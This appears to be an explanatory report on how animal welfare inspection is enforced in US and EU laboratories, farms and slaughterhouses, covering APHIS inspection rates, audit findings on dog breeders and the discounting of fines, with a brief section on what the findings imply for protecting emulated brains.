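# How well animal welfare inspection has been enforced in laboratories, farms and slaughterhouses, and what it implies for inspecting emulated minds

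## What does a welfare inspection regime consist of?

Animal welfare inspection means checking whether people who keep, use or kill animals treat them as a law or a private standard requires. Governments inspect laboratories, farms and slaughterhouses, while charities, retailers and industry bodies run their own schemes. Animals need inspection because they cannot report mistreatment, their owners control who sees them, and owners can often save time or money by treating them worse. Without inspection, a ban on cruelty works only when an employee or a neighbour happens to report something.

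An inspection is a check by a public authority with legal powers, whether or not it announces the visit. An audit is a check by or for a private scheme, and the auditor's powers come from a contract the site has signed.

### The enforcement chain

Any welfare inspection regime needs six parts: a standard, access, detection, a record, a sanction and correction. The *Animal Welfare Act* (U.S. Congress, 1966), the main US law on laboratory animals, illustrates what each involves.

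The Act directs the Secretary of Agriculture to write minimum standards for housing, feeding, sanitation, ventilation and veterinary care, with further requirements for the exercise of dogs and the psychological well-being of primates. Some of these standards are much easier to check than others. An inspector can measure a cage but has to judge whether a monkey's surroundings support its psychological well-being, and two competent inspectors may disagree about the same room.

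The Act lets inspectors enter at all reasonable times and see the premises, the animals and the records that the law requires. But they may not interrupt an experiment in progress, and Congress largely barred the Secretary from making rules about how scientists design their research.

Detection is the step in inspection that legislation can do least about. Congress required a visit to every research facility at least once a year, but it cannot ensure that the inspector notices what is wrong. A single eight-hour visit covers less than a thousandth of the hours in a year, so even a very good observer depends mostly on indirect evidence such as treatment records, healed wounds, worn flooring or what a technician is willing to say. The inspector then has to record any failure to meet a standard, and the recorded failure is called a noncompliance. If the inspector only raises the problem informally,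 the site may well fix it, but the next inspector will not know about it.

The Act allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, and counts each day as a separate offence. It also requires inspectors to return until the facility has corrected every deficiency. Both measures are needed because a fine alone may not improve the animal's conditions, and a facility that faces no fine can safely wait for an inspector before fixing problems. Inspectors have less power to intervene in laboratories. They may confiscate or humanely kill a suffering animal that belongs to a dealer or exhibitor, but in a research facility they may do so only if the experiment no longer needs the animal.

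Weaknesses at each stage of inspection compound. If an authority visits half its sites, and its inspectors notice half the faults there and write up half of what they notice, the record will contain one fault in eight.

### Who does the checking, and who pays

Public inspectors are government employees. Taxes pay for most of their work, though some governments recover part of the cost through fees. In the United States they work for the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), an agency of the Department of Agriculture (USDA). In the European Union each member state appoints a "competent authority". A member state may delegate particular tasks to a body outside government, but only with proof that the body has the expertise and no conflicts of interest. Only public inspectors have legal powers of entry and do not depend on the site for their jobs. However, there are few of them,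 and their number depends on a budget they do not control.

By contrast, an internal committee is always on site but never fully independent of the institution. Every US research facility under the Act must have an animal care committee, usually called an IACUC. According to the U.S. Code, the facility's chief executive appoints at least three members, including a veterinarian and someone with no other tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. The committee checks all animal areas at least every six months. It reports a deficiency to APHIS only if the facility has had a chance to correct it and hasn't, although APHIS inspectors can read the committee's reports when they visit. The institution pays for the committee, and most members are normally its own staff. European establishments instead have an "animal-welfare body", which has a more advisory role and which EU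 law does not require to include an outside member.

Private auditors work for an accreditation or certification scheme. In laboratories the best-known scheme is AAALAC, a private non-profit body that accredits animal programmes through scheduled visits. Sites join voluntarily and pay the scheme, which picks the auditor, so a scheme that fails too many of its members loses income. But schemes also have some reason to protect their reputation, because a label or accreditation that nobody trusts is worth little to the sites that pay for it.

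### What each regime covers

Congress passed the Animal Welfare Act in 1966 largely to stop dealers from stealing pets and selling them to laboratories. Later amendments extended it to zoos, circuses, commercial breeders and transporters, and the 1985 amendments introduced the animal care committees. In the 2024 fiscal year APHIS oversaw about 17,500 licence holders and registered sites with more than a million covered animals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight and Enforcement of the Animal Welfare Act* (2025). The Act does not cover farm animals kept for food, cold-blooded animals, or rats, mice and birds bred for research. USDA regulations already excluded laboratory rats and mice before Congress wrote the exclusion into the Act in 2002, according to the department's *Animal Welfare; Definition of Animal* (2004). The campaign group PETA, in *Rats, Mice, and Birds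 Deserve Protection Under the Animal Welfare Act*, puts these species at about 95 percent of all animals in US laboratories. No complete official count exists to check that figure, since facilities need not report animals that the Act does not cover.

A second federal law, the Health Research Extension Act, fills part of the gap. It covers any live vertebrate, but only in research that US public health agencies fund, according to *Animal Use in Federal Research*, by Congress's audit office, the GAO. The Office of Laboratory Animal Welfare (OLAW) at the National Institutes of Health is in charge and relies largely on institutions' own assurances and reports. A mouse in a company laboratory without such funding can fall outside both laws.

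The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers a wider range of species, including laboratory mice. It protects all live non-human vertebrates, mammal foetuses in the last third of their development, and cephalopods such as octopuses and squid. A procedure falls under the directive if it may cause at least as much pain or distress as the skilled insertion of a needle. Besides carrying out inspections, national authorities must authorise every breeder, supplier and user, and must evaluate each project before it begins, weighing the likely harm to the animals against the expected benefit. Each year they must inspect at least a third of users, chosen by risk, and every establishment that breeds, supplies or uses primates. An "appropriate proportion" of inspections must be unannounced, but the directive gives no figure. Each state sets its own penalties. The European Commission can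 examine a national inspectorate if it has due reason for concern.

No federal law in the United States sets general welfare standards for animals on farms. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958 requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs and other livestock insensible to pain before killing them. It provides separately for religious slaughter, and USDA does not apply it to poultry. USDA's Food Safety and Inspection Service enforces the act through staff who are already in the plant because meat must be officially inspected before sale. The EU regulates both farming and slaughter. It has general rules for farmed animals, specific rules for laying hens, meat chickens, pigs and calves, and a 2009 regulation on killing that covers poultry. In both the US and the EU, officials are in slaughterhouses on most working days, but European farms may go years between visits.

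Private farm assurance schemes regulate some of the same practices by contract. Red Tractor and RSPCA Assured are British examples, and Certified Humane and Global Animal Partnership are American ones. A farmer pays a fee and accepts audits against the scheme's standards in order to use its label or sell to a retailer that requires one. Some standards are close to the legal minimum and others are well above it. A scheme can audit only its members, and its heaviest penalty is expulsion, which does more harm to a farmer the more their buyers care about certification. Some governments inspect certified farms less, a policy known as earned recognition, so private audits partly replace public inspection on those farms.

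### Why violation counts mislead

The obvious way to judge any of these regimes is to count the violations it records. Taken alone, the count tells us very little, because it is a product of four things:

recorded violations = sites visited × faults per site × share noticed × share written up

Only the number of faults per site describes the animals' conditions, while the other three terms describe the inspectorate. Suppose an authority oversees 1,000 sites, each with two serious faults on any given day. In the first year its inspectors visit every site, notice 40 percent of the faults and write up all of those, which gives 800 violations. In the second year the total drops to 400. Each of the invented histories below could explain that drop.

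| What happened | Sites visited | Faults per site | Share noticed | Share written up | Violations recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1,000 | 2 | 40% | 100% | 800 |
| Sites improved | 1,000 | 1 | 40% | 100% | 400 |
| Half the visits | 500 | 2 | 40% | 100% | 400 |
| Hastier visits | 1,000 | 2 | 20% | 100% | 400 |
| More quiet words | 1,000 | 2 | 40% | 50% | 400 |
| Sites got worse, fewer and hastier visits | 500 | 4 | 20% | 100% | 400 |

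Dividing by the number of visits reveals when the authority simply made half as many visits, but hasty visits and informal warnings can still look like real improvement. In the bottom row, the rate per visit is the same as in the first year, although the sites have become twice as bad.

Choosing sites by risk also distorts violation counts. If half of the 1,000 sites have four faults each and the rest have none, then at the first year's rate of detection, 500 visits to sites picked at random would find about 400 violations, and 500 visits to the bad half would find 800. Welfare will therefore seem to decline as an authority gets better at finding its worst sites. APHIS says it allocates visits by risk, and EU law requires this, so the violation rates of both describe the sites that officials chose to visit.

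These problems affect the American figures. The Congressional Research Service reports that the number of APHIS animal care inspectors and their supervisors fell from 130 in the 2024 fiscal year to 115 by March 2025. It also reports that USDA's inspector general found that APHIS did not consistently document violations at dog breeders. A drop in recorded violations during such a period would be weak evidence that care had improved.

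### Better tests

A more direct test of detection is to send a second team to the same sites within days, without showing it the first team's notes. Suppose the first team lists 40 faults, the second lists 50, and 20 appear on both lists. The first team then caught 20 of the second team's 50, or 40 percent. If it caught the same share of all faults, there are about 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100 in total, and neither team found 30 of them. Ecologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and recapturing fish. The method assumes that the teams miss things independently, which is optimistic. If both teams visit in the daytime and rough handling happens at night, neither will see it, so the estimated total will be too low and the first team's estimated detection rate too high. Sites may also tidy up after the first visit.

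Random, unannounced visits show how common bad conditions are across all sites. If an authority picks 100 of its 1,000 sites at random and finds a serious fault at 30 of them, it can be fairly confident that inspectors of the same skill would find one at between 21 and 39 percent of all sites. Random selection avoids the distortion caused by choosing sites according to risk, and the lack of warning gives staff no time to prepare. The estimate still leaves out faults that inspectors cannot see, so the method works best together with a second team.

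Covert footage shows how people behave when they think no official is watching, which visits of either sort miss. An investigator takes a job at the site and films for weeks. If the film shows workers beating animals at a place that passed inspection the month before, something in the chain failed there. It is much harder to infer how often that happens elsewhere. Campaign groups tend to pick sites on tip-offs and publish the worst few minutes, and an investigation that finds nothing rarely becomes a film. Footage could be used to estimate how often inspections fail this way only if the group chose its sites at random and reported on every one it entered.

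### Emulated brains

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce how a particular brain works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reserves the term for models that implement the brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation need only match the brain's outputs.

A human emulation is "likely a few decades away", according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, and philosophers dispute whether an emulation could feel anything. Work on emulating small animals is further along, and these emulations are natural to compare with laboratory animals. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed a "principle of analogy" for judging how researchers should treat virtual animals, whose moral status he considered uncertain. An experiment too painful for a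 living mouse may be too painful for an emulated one. Because we cannot know, Sandberg recommended erring on the side of caution in a later talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015).

Inspection is worth studying because anyone with access to the computer running an emulation could erase, alter or secretly copy it, as Sandberg has observed. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, draws on this observation and concludes that protecting emulations is more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics. Would-be regulators have few precedents. Prisons and care homes also hold people at the mercy of those in charge, but many of those people can tell an inspector what happened to them. An emulated mouse could not, and an emulated human could speak only through equipment that its owner controls. Animal inspection has dealt for decades with subjects who cannot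 testify, using public inspectors, internal committees and private auditors side by side. This mixture is relevant to emulations because Chomanski expects several competing overseers to protect them better than a single central one.

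## How often and how thoroughly does the US government inspect under the Animal Welfare Act?

APHIS makes close to 10,000 inspections a year under the Act, enough to reach about 60% of the businesses and institutions it oversees if it visited none of them twice. Laboratories get a disproportionate share of inspections because the Act sets a yearly minimum for them. It is harder to find out how thorough the inspections are. The best evidence comes from government auditors who observed inspections of dog breeders.

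### How an inspection works

Before APHIS licenses a breeder, dealer or exhibitor, it carries out an announced inspection, at which the applicant must show full compliance with the regulations. Applicants who fail can ask for up to two more attempts, according to the Congressional Research Service. The licence lasts three years, and the holder must pass another announced inspection to get a new one. Research facilities only have to register, and they can do so without a prior inspection.

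After that, compliance visits are unannounced. A new licence holder gets the first one within three months, according to USDA's budget notes for 2027, and an algorithm then sets the interval between visits by risk. Inspectors look at the animals, the buildings, the records, the programme of veterinary care and how staff handle and care for the animals. At a dog breeder, according to the USDA Office of Inspector General's February 2025 audit, *Animal Care Program Oversight of Dog Breeder Inspections*, the inspector should see every enclosure, the food store, the medicines, the vaccination records and the exercise plans, and should also handle and examine a number of dogs that depends on how many the breeder keeps.

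The ASPCA (2026), an American animal charity that campaigns against large commercial kennels, reports that licensed dog dealers turned inspectors away more than 150 times in 2025, even though dealers tell APHIS which hours suit them. Inspectors can cite a breeder for being unavailable.

The inspector then writes a report in eFile, APHIS's database, and lists each failure as a separate noncompliance. Inspectors grade a serious noncompliance as "direct" if it is having a serious or severe effect on an animal's health and well-being at the time of the visit, and "critical" if it had such an effect. Failing to treat a dog's broken leg would be a direct noncompliance if the dog is still suffering from it during the visit, and a critical one if the dog died of the injury last month. Inspectors also mark a noncompliance as "repeat" if they cited the same subsection of the rules at the last inspection,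 or at least three times in the past three years.

Every direct or critical noncompliance automatically triggers a review for possible enforcement. For other failures, APHIS may set a deadline for correction and schedule more frequent visits. In 2025 it made about 328 "focused" inspections, which follow up on a known problem or a complaint. It publishes inspection reports in an online database.

### Workload and staff

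The number of sites has grown faster than the number of inspections. The 2021 figures below come from *Trends In Animal Welfare Act Enforcement In The United States*, a summary by Faunalytics, a research group that serves animal advocates. The rest come from the Inspector General, the Congressional Research Service and USDA. The last column is simple division.

| Year | Licensees and registrants | Inspections | Inspections per 100 licensees and registrants |
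|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 11,785 | 7,670 | 65 |
| 2023 | over 16,000 | over 10,000 | about 62 |
| 2024 | about 17,500 | about 9,700 | about 55 |
| 2025 | close to 16,500 | about 9,800 | about 59 |

These totals overstate how often inspectors arrive unannounced, because about 2,200 of the inspections in 2025 were announced visits to people who wanted a new licence, a renewal or an extra site. Only 5,255 were routine unannounced inspections, or about 32 for every 100 licensees and registrants. USDA lists laboratory visits separately, and if the 5,255 excludes them, the rate rises to about 39 per 100. The three-yearly renewal visits date from a 2020 rule that APHIS finished phasing in during September 2024, according to the American Kennel Club's *Current Animal Welfare Act* (2026). Some of the growth in inspections since 2021 therefore probably comes from these announced visits.

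The number of inspectors and supervisors fell from 130 to 115 by March 2025, as the whole animal care staff fell from 221 to 191. In August 2025 the news service ScienceInsider counted 77 inspectors for about 900 research facilities and thousands of zoos, breeders and transporters, according to CM Law Library's *U.S. APHIS Inspector Shortage Threatens Animal Welfare Act Oversight*. That count may leave out supervisors, so comparing 115 with 77 may overstate the decline. If 77 people carried out 9,800 inspections a year, each would make about 127, or one every two working days, including travel and writing the report.

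APHIS has lost more than a third of its inspectors over a few years, while the number of sites it oversees has risen from under 8,000 to over 17,000, according to Vet Candy's *USDA Faces ‘Impossible’ Task in Overseeing Lab Animal Welfare Amid Shrinking Workforce*. The article attributes most of the growth to animal transport services and to birds, which APHIS has only recently begun to regulate. A transporter may need less of an inspector's time than a kennel with 200 dogs, so the workload has probably not doubled along with the number of sites.

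APHIS lost 2,105 employees in 2025, a quarter of its workforce, according to DTN's *USDA's Staffing Cuts Detailed* (2025). A count published by Farm Policy News in 2026 puts the loss at 23 percent. Both figures cover all the agency's programmes, most of which deal with pests and livestock disease. USDA has since begun to rebuild the inspectorate, and reported in September 2026 that it had hired a dozen veterinarians and put 98 inspectors through new training (*USDA Announces Actions Marking New Era of Companion Animal Welfare*, reprinted by the Wisconsin radio station WTAQ, 2026). If all 98 still work there, USDA has more inspectors than ScienceInsider counted but probably still fewer than in 2024.

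### Laboratories

The Act explicitly requires yearly inspections only for research facilities. The Congressional Research Service writes that the law also requires yearly inspections of breeders, but the ASPCA says no law sets how often breeders must be inspected.

In total, APHIS made more than enough inspections in 2025 to meet the duty. It made nearly 1,200 unannounced inspections at 897 registered research facilities, or about 1.3 each. Some facilities may still not have been visited, since a large university may take up several inspections. Laboratories are about 5 percent of the sites APHIS oversees and received about 12 percent of its inspections.

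The Scientist's *USDA Only Carries Out Partial Inspections of Some Animal Labs* reports that APHIS has made only partial inspections of laboratories with AAALAC accreditation since February 2019, and that the public learned of this through a Harvard law clinic's records request. Two animal protection groups sued in 2022, arguing that a partial inspection does not satisfy the Act. A court dismissed the case, and the groups were appealing in May 2025. Whether APHIS meets its duty to inspect these laboratories appears to depend on whether the Act requires a full inspection.

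Even a full inspection of a laboratory may find little that the institution has not already reported. In February 2025, USDA veterinarians made an unannounced inspection of animals, facilities and records across the University of Wisconsin's Madison campus and issued three citations. University staff had already discovered, reported and acted on all three incidents, according to UW–Madison's *February 4, 2025* (2025), the university's own account, which cites the inspectors' report. The campus may have had no other faults that week, but the inspectors' report is better evidence of the university's willingness to report itself than of the inspectors' ability to find problems.

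### What auditors saw at dog breeders

Nobody has published a comparable test of laboratory inspections, so this report instead uses an audit of dog breeders by the Inspector General, USDA's internal watchdog. The auditors accompanied APHIS inspectors to some kennels to see whether breeders had corrected earlier violations. They also reviewed the inspection, complaint and enforcement files of some licensed breeders and dealers.

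Inspectors recorded at least one noncompliance at 80 percent of the breeders they visited. Examples include dogs with no water, untreated dental disease, matted hair, contaminated food, and enclosures with sharp edges. The audit's summary says that 80 percent "had not fully corrected" their noncompliances, but the detailed finding doesn't show this, because a breeder could have fixed all its old faults and had a new one. Some noncompliances were repeats, but the published version redacts the number.

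The 80 percent figure is also weak evidence about breeders in general. The auditors chose kennels by judgement instead of at random, based partly on the number of earlier noncompliances and partly on the time since the last inspection, so they were likely to find problems.

The findings about the inspectors themselves are more useful, because they depend less on which breeders the auditors chose:

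- For 95 percent of the breeders whose files the auditors reviewed, APHIS had not kept to its own schedule.
- Across the period they examined, 29 percent of inspections were late. At three breeders the inspector came more than a year after the due date.
- In 57 percent of the routine inspections they watched, the inspector left out at least one of six things: medicines, food storage, some of the enclosures, vaccination records, exercise plans, or the hands-on examination of enough dogs.
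- APHIS failed to close 69 percent of complaints about the sampled breeders by its deadline, which was 30 days until April 2023 and 45 days afterwards.

The third figure probably makes inspections look more thorough than they usually are. The inspectors knew that auditors were standing next to them, and most people work more carefully when watched. The figure also counts only skipped steps, and an inspector could complete all six and still overlook a sick dog.

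Inspectors can miss a violation during an inspection or leave it out of the report afterward. In one episode, two inspectors did not notice that dogs had no water, although the regulations require continuous access to it. When federal auditors pointed this out at the end of the review, both inspectors agreed that the dogs should have had water, but only one included the violation in the final inspection report. In another case, an inspector did not cite a breeder whose dog had died in a fight with a cage mate. APHIS's guide calls for a critical noncompliance when incompatible dogs housed together cause a death, so the omission also prevented the automatic enforcement review that such a citation triggers.

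The auditors could see what an inspector skipped, but they did not inspect the kennels separately, so the audit gives no estimate of the share of violations inspectors miss.

Another problem is that the public version blacks out the number of breeders, inspections and complaints, as well as the states and dates, with privacy given as the reason. Without the numbers, nobody outside the government can work out a margin of error. Kauffman (2025), in *USDA inspections of dog breeders are often late and incomplete*, calls redaction on this scale relatively unusual and says it leaves some key findings meaningless. A result of 57 percent could mean 4 inspections out of 7 or 400 out of 700, and 80 percent could mean 4 kennels out of 5. The 95 percent figure is a little more informative because it requires a group of at least 19.

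These rates should not be applied to laboratories. Unlike a family kennel, a laboratory has a veterinarian and an animal care committee, and its inspection covers different things. But APHIS uses the same small inspectorate for both, and inspectors who skip records at a kennel seem unlikely to always be thorough at a university.

### APHIS's explanation and what it has changed

APHIS generally agreed with the findings. Its officials blamed the late inspections partly on eFile, which did not always calculate the right due date, so inspectors had to work it out by hand. Several inspectors mentioned a lack of staff, and officials also pointed to a national shortage of veterinarians. Officials said that APHIS investigates all complaints, taking the most urgent first, but gives this work low priority when staff are short.

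Staff shortages explain late visits well, and hurried ones to some extent, but they do not explain why an inspector who has just agreed that dogs need water would leave the missing water out of the report. The low priority given to complaints is also questionable. A quarter of the complaints in the auditors' sample led APHIS to find a noncompliance, while its routine unannounced inspections report a welfare problem at only about 3 percent of sites. The sampled breeders had worse records than most, so this comparison somewhat overstates how well complaints identify problems. The fieldwork took place before the staff losses of 2025, and lateness may have increased since.

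The Inspector General had already audited dog breeder oversight, at the request of two members of Congress in 2017, and published the results in June 2021. That audit found that the database APHIS then used contained unreliable data, and that the agency did not consistently respond to complaints or document what came of them. The pandemic kept the auditors from watching any inspections. APHIS accepted the recommendations, which included making sure that the data problems did not carry over into eFile, and the department had formally closed all of them by the end of the 2023 fiscal year. Yet the later audit found wrong due dates in eFile and complaints handled late, and when the auditors asked for a list of open complaints about dog breeders, the system could not produce one. The earlier audit was mainly about inconsistency and the later one about lateness, so the failures were not identical,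 but closing the recommendations clearly did not mean the underlying problems had gone away.

The 2025 audit recommended that APHIS correct the scheduling algorithm, train inspectors on dog breeders, make inspections consistent, track complaints to closure, and reassess how much priority complaints deserve. APHIS promised to finish all five by 30 November 2025. In the statement WTAQ reprinted, USDA said it had "fully implemented" every recommendation to make inspection more thorough and consistent. It described a four-part refresher course, a job aid, monthly knowledge checks, and a return to photographing noncompliances. It also said APHIS had inspected dog breeders and brokers over 2,000 times in 2026.

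These steps address skipped checks. A checklist makes it harder for inspectors to forget the vaccination records, and photographs let a supervisor see what the written report leaves out. But the statement does not mention complaints or the faulty due dates, or include any measure of whether inspections have improved. The department is assessing its own work, and its record on the last set of closed recommendations is a reason to wait for an outside check. The cheapest check would be for the auditors to accompany inspectors again and publish the numbers this time.

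### Has breeder compliance risen?

In 2026, USDA announced that average compliance among dog breeding facilities had risen from 67 percent in 2015 to over 92 percent in 2025, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Multi-agency federal effort cracking down on abusive dog breeders and dogfighting rings*. The department credited better regulation and the industry's cooperation.

The audit does not refute the 92 percent national compliance rate. Even if only 8 percent of breeders are noncompliant, auditors who deliberately visit kennels with bad records can find problems at 80 percent of the kennels they visit.

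A better reason for doubt is that a compliance rate, like a violation count, can improve simply because inspectors write down less. Suppose that 40 percent of breeders have a fault on any given day, in both years. If inspectors record it at five out of six of those breeders, the compliance rate is 67 percent. If they record it at one in five, the rate is 92 percent, even though conditions for the dogs are the same. A collapse in recording that large would be surprising, so some of the improvement is probably real. But a smaller decline could account for a good part of it, and some testimony supports this. Former USDA employees say in National Geographic's *USDA accused of ignoring animal welfare violations in favor of business interests* that inspectors were discouraged from documenting poor welfare.

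USDA reports that, across all types of site, about 97 percent were "substantially compliant" at routine unannounced inspections in 2025. Its budget notes explain, in a passage on new licence holders, that the phrase means inspectors identified no noncompliance that affected animal welfare. A site can therefore have violations on its report and still count as substantially compliant.

The licensing figures suggest how much difference this makes. In the same year APHIS made 1,613 announced inspections of licence holders who wanted a new licence and issued about 1,440 licences, or 89 for every 100 inspections. These applicants knew the date and had good reason to fix problems beforehand, so they should have done better than sites inspected without notice. They appear to have done worse, most likely because a new licence requires full compliance. The 89 percent is only a rough guide, because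 some applicants needed a second or third visit, which lowers the ratio. If the 92 percent for breeders rests on the looser definition, it overstates how many breeders meet the whole standard.

The ASPCA counted 680 violations at licensed dog dealers in 2025, using USDA's own data. If APHIS inspected these dealers about 2,000 times that year, as it did in 2026, and 8 percent of inspections found a problem, then all 680 violations came from about 160 visits, an average of more than four each. That is possible, because bad kennels tend to have several problems at once, but some of the violations may instead have come from breeders whom USDA counts as compliant.

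One in three active dog dealers had no compliance inspection in 2025, according to the ASPCA. APHIS inspects breeders with poor records more often, so the uninspected third may be better than average, in which case the published compliance rate is too low. The rate could also be too high, because breeders who turn inspectors away contribute no findings about their animals and may keep them in the worst conditions.

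State inspectors occasionally cover the same sites as federal ones. Ridglan Farms, a Wisconsin company that bred beagles for research, faced nearly 500 state violations without any federal enforcement, according to CBS News' *Thousands of beagles bred for research get a new life*, and more than 2,000 dogs left the facility in 2026. State and federal rules differ, a lack of enforcement does not prove that federal inspectors saw nothing, and one kennel cannot establish the national rate. But USDA could test its 92 percent figure far better by comparing state and federal reports for every breeder that both inspect than by relying on another year of its own reports.

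## What happens in the United States after a violation is found?

In the 2025 fiscal year, APHIS issued 275 official warnings under the Animal Welfare Act and obtained $5,500 in fines, which is less than the maximum for a single violation. A year earlier, the fines had exceeded $1 million. The drop followed a June 2024 Supreme Court ruling that left it unclear whether USDA can fine anyone without a jury. But for decades before the ruling, APHIS had settled cases for a small fraction of the legal maximum.

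### From citation to sanction

After citing a facility, APHIS typically sets a date for correction, and its investigators step in if the facility has not complied, according to APHIS's *Animal Welfare Act Enforcement* (2025). Serious violations, such as a death through negligence, can go to the investigators directly. They collect documents and interview witnesses, and if the evidence holds up, APHIS chooses among the outcomes that APHIS's *Enforcement Summaries* describes:

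- An official warning tells the facility that APHIS may seek penalties if the violation continues. APHIS does not regard a warning as a penalty or even as an enforcement action.
- In a settlement, or "stipulation", the facility gives up its right to a hearing and usually pays a reduced fine. It generally has 30 days to accept. Some settlements involve no money, and the owner instead surrenders a licence and disperses the animals.
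- For an administrative order, USDA's lawyers file a complaint with a judge who works inside the department. The judge can impose a fine, order the facility to stop, or suspend or revoke a licence. The loser can appeal within USDA and then to a federal appeals court.
- USDA can also refer a case to the Justice Department, which can sue or prosecute.

Laboratories face fewer of these sanctions than kennels do. They are registered rather than licensed, so USDA has no licence to revoke. The Act's criminal provision carries up to a year in prison and a $2,500 fine, but it covers dealers, exhibitors and auction operators and does not mention research facilities, according to the U.S. Code's *Violations by licensees*. If a laboratory ignores warnings, USDA can do little except fine it or order it to stop the violations.

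Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum fine per violation from $10,000 to $14,575 for violations since 29 May 2025, according to *Adjusted civil monetary penalties* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. Each day counts separately, so leaving a dog's wound untreated for ten days could bring a fine of up to $145,750. Campaigners, including the Animal Welfare Institute, often say the maximum also applies per animal. The statute contains no such rule, but APHIS's penalty guidelines have counted each animal that dies as a separate violation. A facility that knowingly disobeys an order to stop owes only $2,185 a day, on top of any fine for the violation itself.

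### How APHIS discounted its fines

The Act requires USDA to consider the size of the business, the gravity of the violation, the violator's good faith and any earlier violations. APHIS turned these factors into a worksheet and added two discounts of its own. In a 2014 audit of research facilities, the USDA Office of Inspector General calculated the lowest fine that the 2012 version of the worksheet could produce, using the example of a small business with no earlier violations that commits one minor violation.

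| Step | Reduction | Fine after reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Legal maximum | none | $10,000 |
| Small business | 50% of the maximum | $5,000 |
| No earlier violations | 30% of the maximum | $2,000 |
| Minor violation | 17% of the maximum | $300 |
| Good faith | 25% of what remains | $225 |
| Settling without a hearing | 75% of what remains | $56 |
| APHIS's discretion | 30% of what remains | $39 |

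The auditors also reviewed 30 settlement offers from 2012 and found that APHIS had cut the fines by 57 to 97 percent, or 86 percent on average, even though most of the violations had harmed or killed animals. In one case, a Texas transporter left 14 dogs overnight in a truck with its engine running, and the exhaust suffocated all of them. The transporter believed that the ventilation was working. APHIS thought the worksheet's figure was too high for the circumstances and took off the full 30 percent, which reduced its offer to $17,150, or $1,225 per dog. The transporter rejected the offer and asked for a hearing.

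The way APHIS counted violations lowered some fines further. At an Oklahoma breeder, an inspector and two auditors saw a dog with exposed leg bones, and the breeder admitted the bones had been exposed for at least seven days. APHIS counted one violation instead of seven because it did not have a photograph from each day. The auditors thought the breeder's admission was enough evidence and calculated that the other six days should have added $22,286 to the fine.

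APHIS said it offered low settlements partly because USDA's own judges tended to award less than it asked for, and violators could then claim that its demands were excessive. The auditors checked 94 decisions and found that this was rarely a problem. In 71, judges suspended, revoked or denied a licence, or disqualified the violator, often with a fine as well. They awarded less than USDA's lawyers would have sought in only 11 of the others, and in seven of those the fine still matched or exceeded the settlement offer.

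Congress had already raised the maximum fine in 2008, from an inflation-adjusted $3,750 to $10,000. In 2012 APHIS cancelled much of that increase by raising its discount for settling from 50 to 75 percent, to match its other programmes. The change halved the median fine in the 30 cases the auditors reviewed, from $12,501 to $6,251.

The Inspector General had made similar criticisms in 1995, 2005 and 2010. The 1995 and 2005 audits reported that violators regarded fines as a normal cost of business, and in 2005 inspectors said that weak enforcement undermined their authority. The 2010 audit, which covered problem dog dealers, found that APHIS had misused its guidelines to lower fines in about a third of the cases sampled (USDA Office of Inspector General, 2010). By 2014 APHIS was applying the guidelines more accurately, but the guidelines had become more lenient.

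Some serious cases never reached the worksheet. In 2011 APHIS had a backlog of more than 2,000 investigations and began closing old or weak ones in bulk. The auditors found at least 59 that APHIS should have kept open under its own criteria. One airline had 22 open cases, ten of them serious, in which 13 animals had died. APHIS sent the airline a single warning letter for all of them.

### Fines since 2023

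The table below covers only the Animal Welfare Act. The 2024 figures come from the Congressional Research Service and the others from APHIS.

| Fiscal year | Cases opened | Warnings | Settlements with a fine | Administrative orders | Licences suspended or revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 262 | – | 15 (over $222,000) | 19 (over $35,000) | – |
| 2024 | 209 | 134 | 39 ($461,675) | 19 ($606,583) | 16 |
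| 2025 | 240 | 275 | 0 | 8 ($5,500) | 3 |

None of the $869,947 in settlements that APHIS reported for 2025 came from Animal Welfare Act cases. The total covers 487 settlements across the whole agency, and those listed for its plant, livestock and border programmes add up to exactly that amount. Most of the money came from people who brought in plants, seeds or food illegally.

The ASPCA counted about 680 breeder violations from September 2024 to October 2025 and reports that none led to a fine. APHIS mentions a $1,000 penalty against a breeder in the 2025 fiscal year but does not give the species. Even if that breeder kept dogs, fines would still be very rare.

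### *SEC v. Jarkesy*

The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in certain lawsuits over more than $20. In *SEC v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held on 27 June 2024 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, could not use its own in-house judges to fine people for securities fraud. The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that a fine meant to punish is a remedy that common-law courts traditionally gave, so the right to a jury applies. The Court recognises an exception for "public rights", a loosely defined group of matters that Congress may leave to agencies. Fraud did not qualify because ordinary courts had heard fraud cases since before the country was founded.

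USDA also imposes its fines in-house, and the Animal Welfare Act gives it no clear alternative. In her dissent in *Jarkesy*, Justice Sotomayor named the department among the agencies that can seek civil penalties only in-house. Within days of the decision, the law firm Duane Morris published an analysis titled *Supreme Court Guts USDA's Power to Assess Civil Penalties* (2024).

But the Court did not overrule an older case, *Atlas Roofing*, which allows in-house fines for breaches of workplace safety rules. The Court said those rules resembled a detailed building code and did not derive from the common law. Standards for cage size and sanitation seem closer to a building code than to fraud. Delcianna Winders, who directs an animal law institute at Vermont Law and Graduate School, made a similar argument in Courthouse News' *Study says Supreme Court ruling led to less Animal Welfare Act enforcement*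 (2025). She said animal welfare violations did not exist at the founding, so fines for them should fall under public rights.

Appeals courts have since disagreed about how wide the exception is. The Third and Fourth Circuits have allowed in-house fines for breaking air cargo and nursing home rules, because those rules set detailed requirements unknown to the common law. The Fifth Circuit rejected in-house fines for selling unauthorised vapes, comparing such cases to old lawsuits over bad food and wine. In March 2026 it held that even some orders to stop, with no fine attached, must come from a court. The Supreme Court has agreed to hear *Sun Valley*, a case about fines on a farm that employed foreign workers, and may settle part of the dispute.

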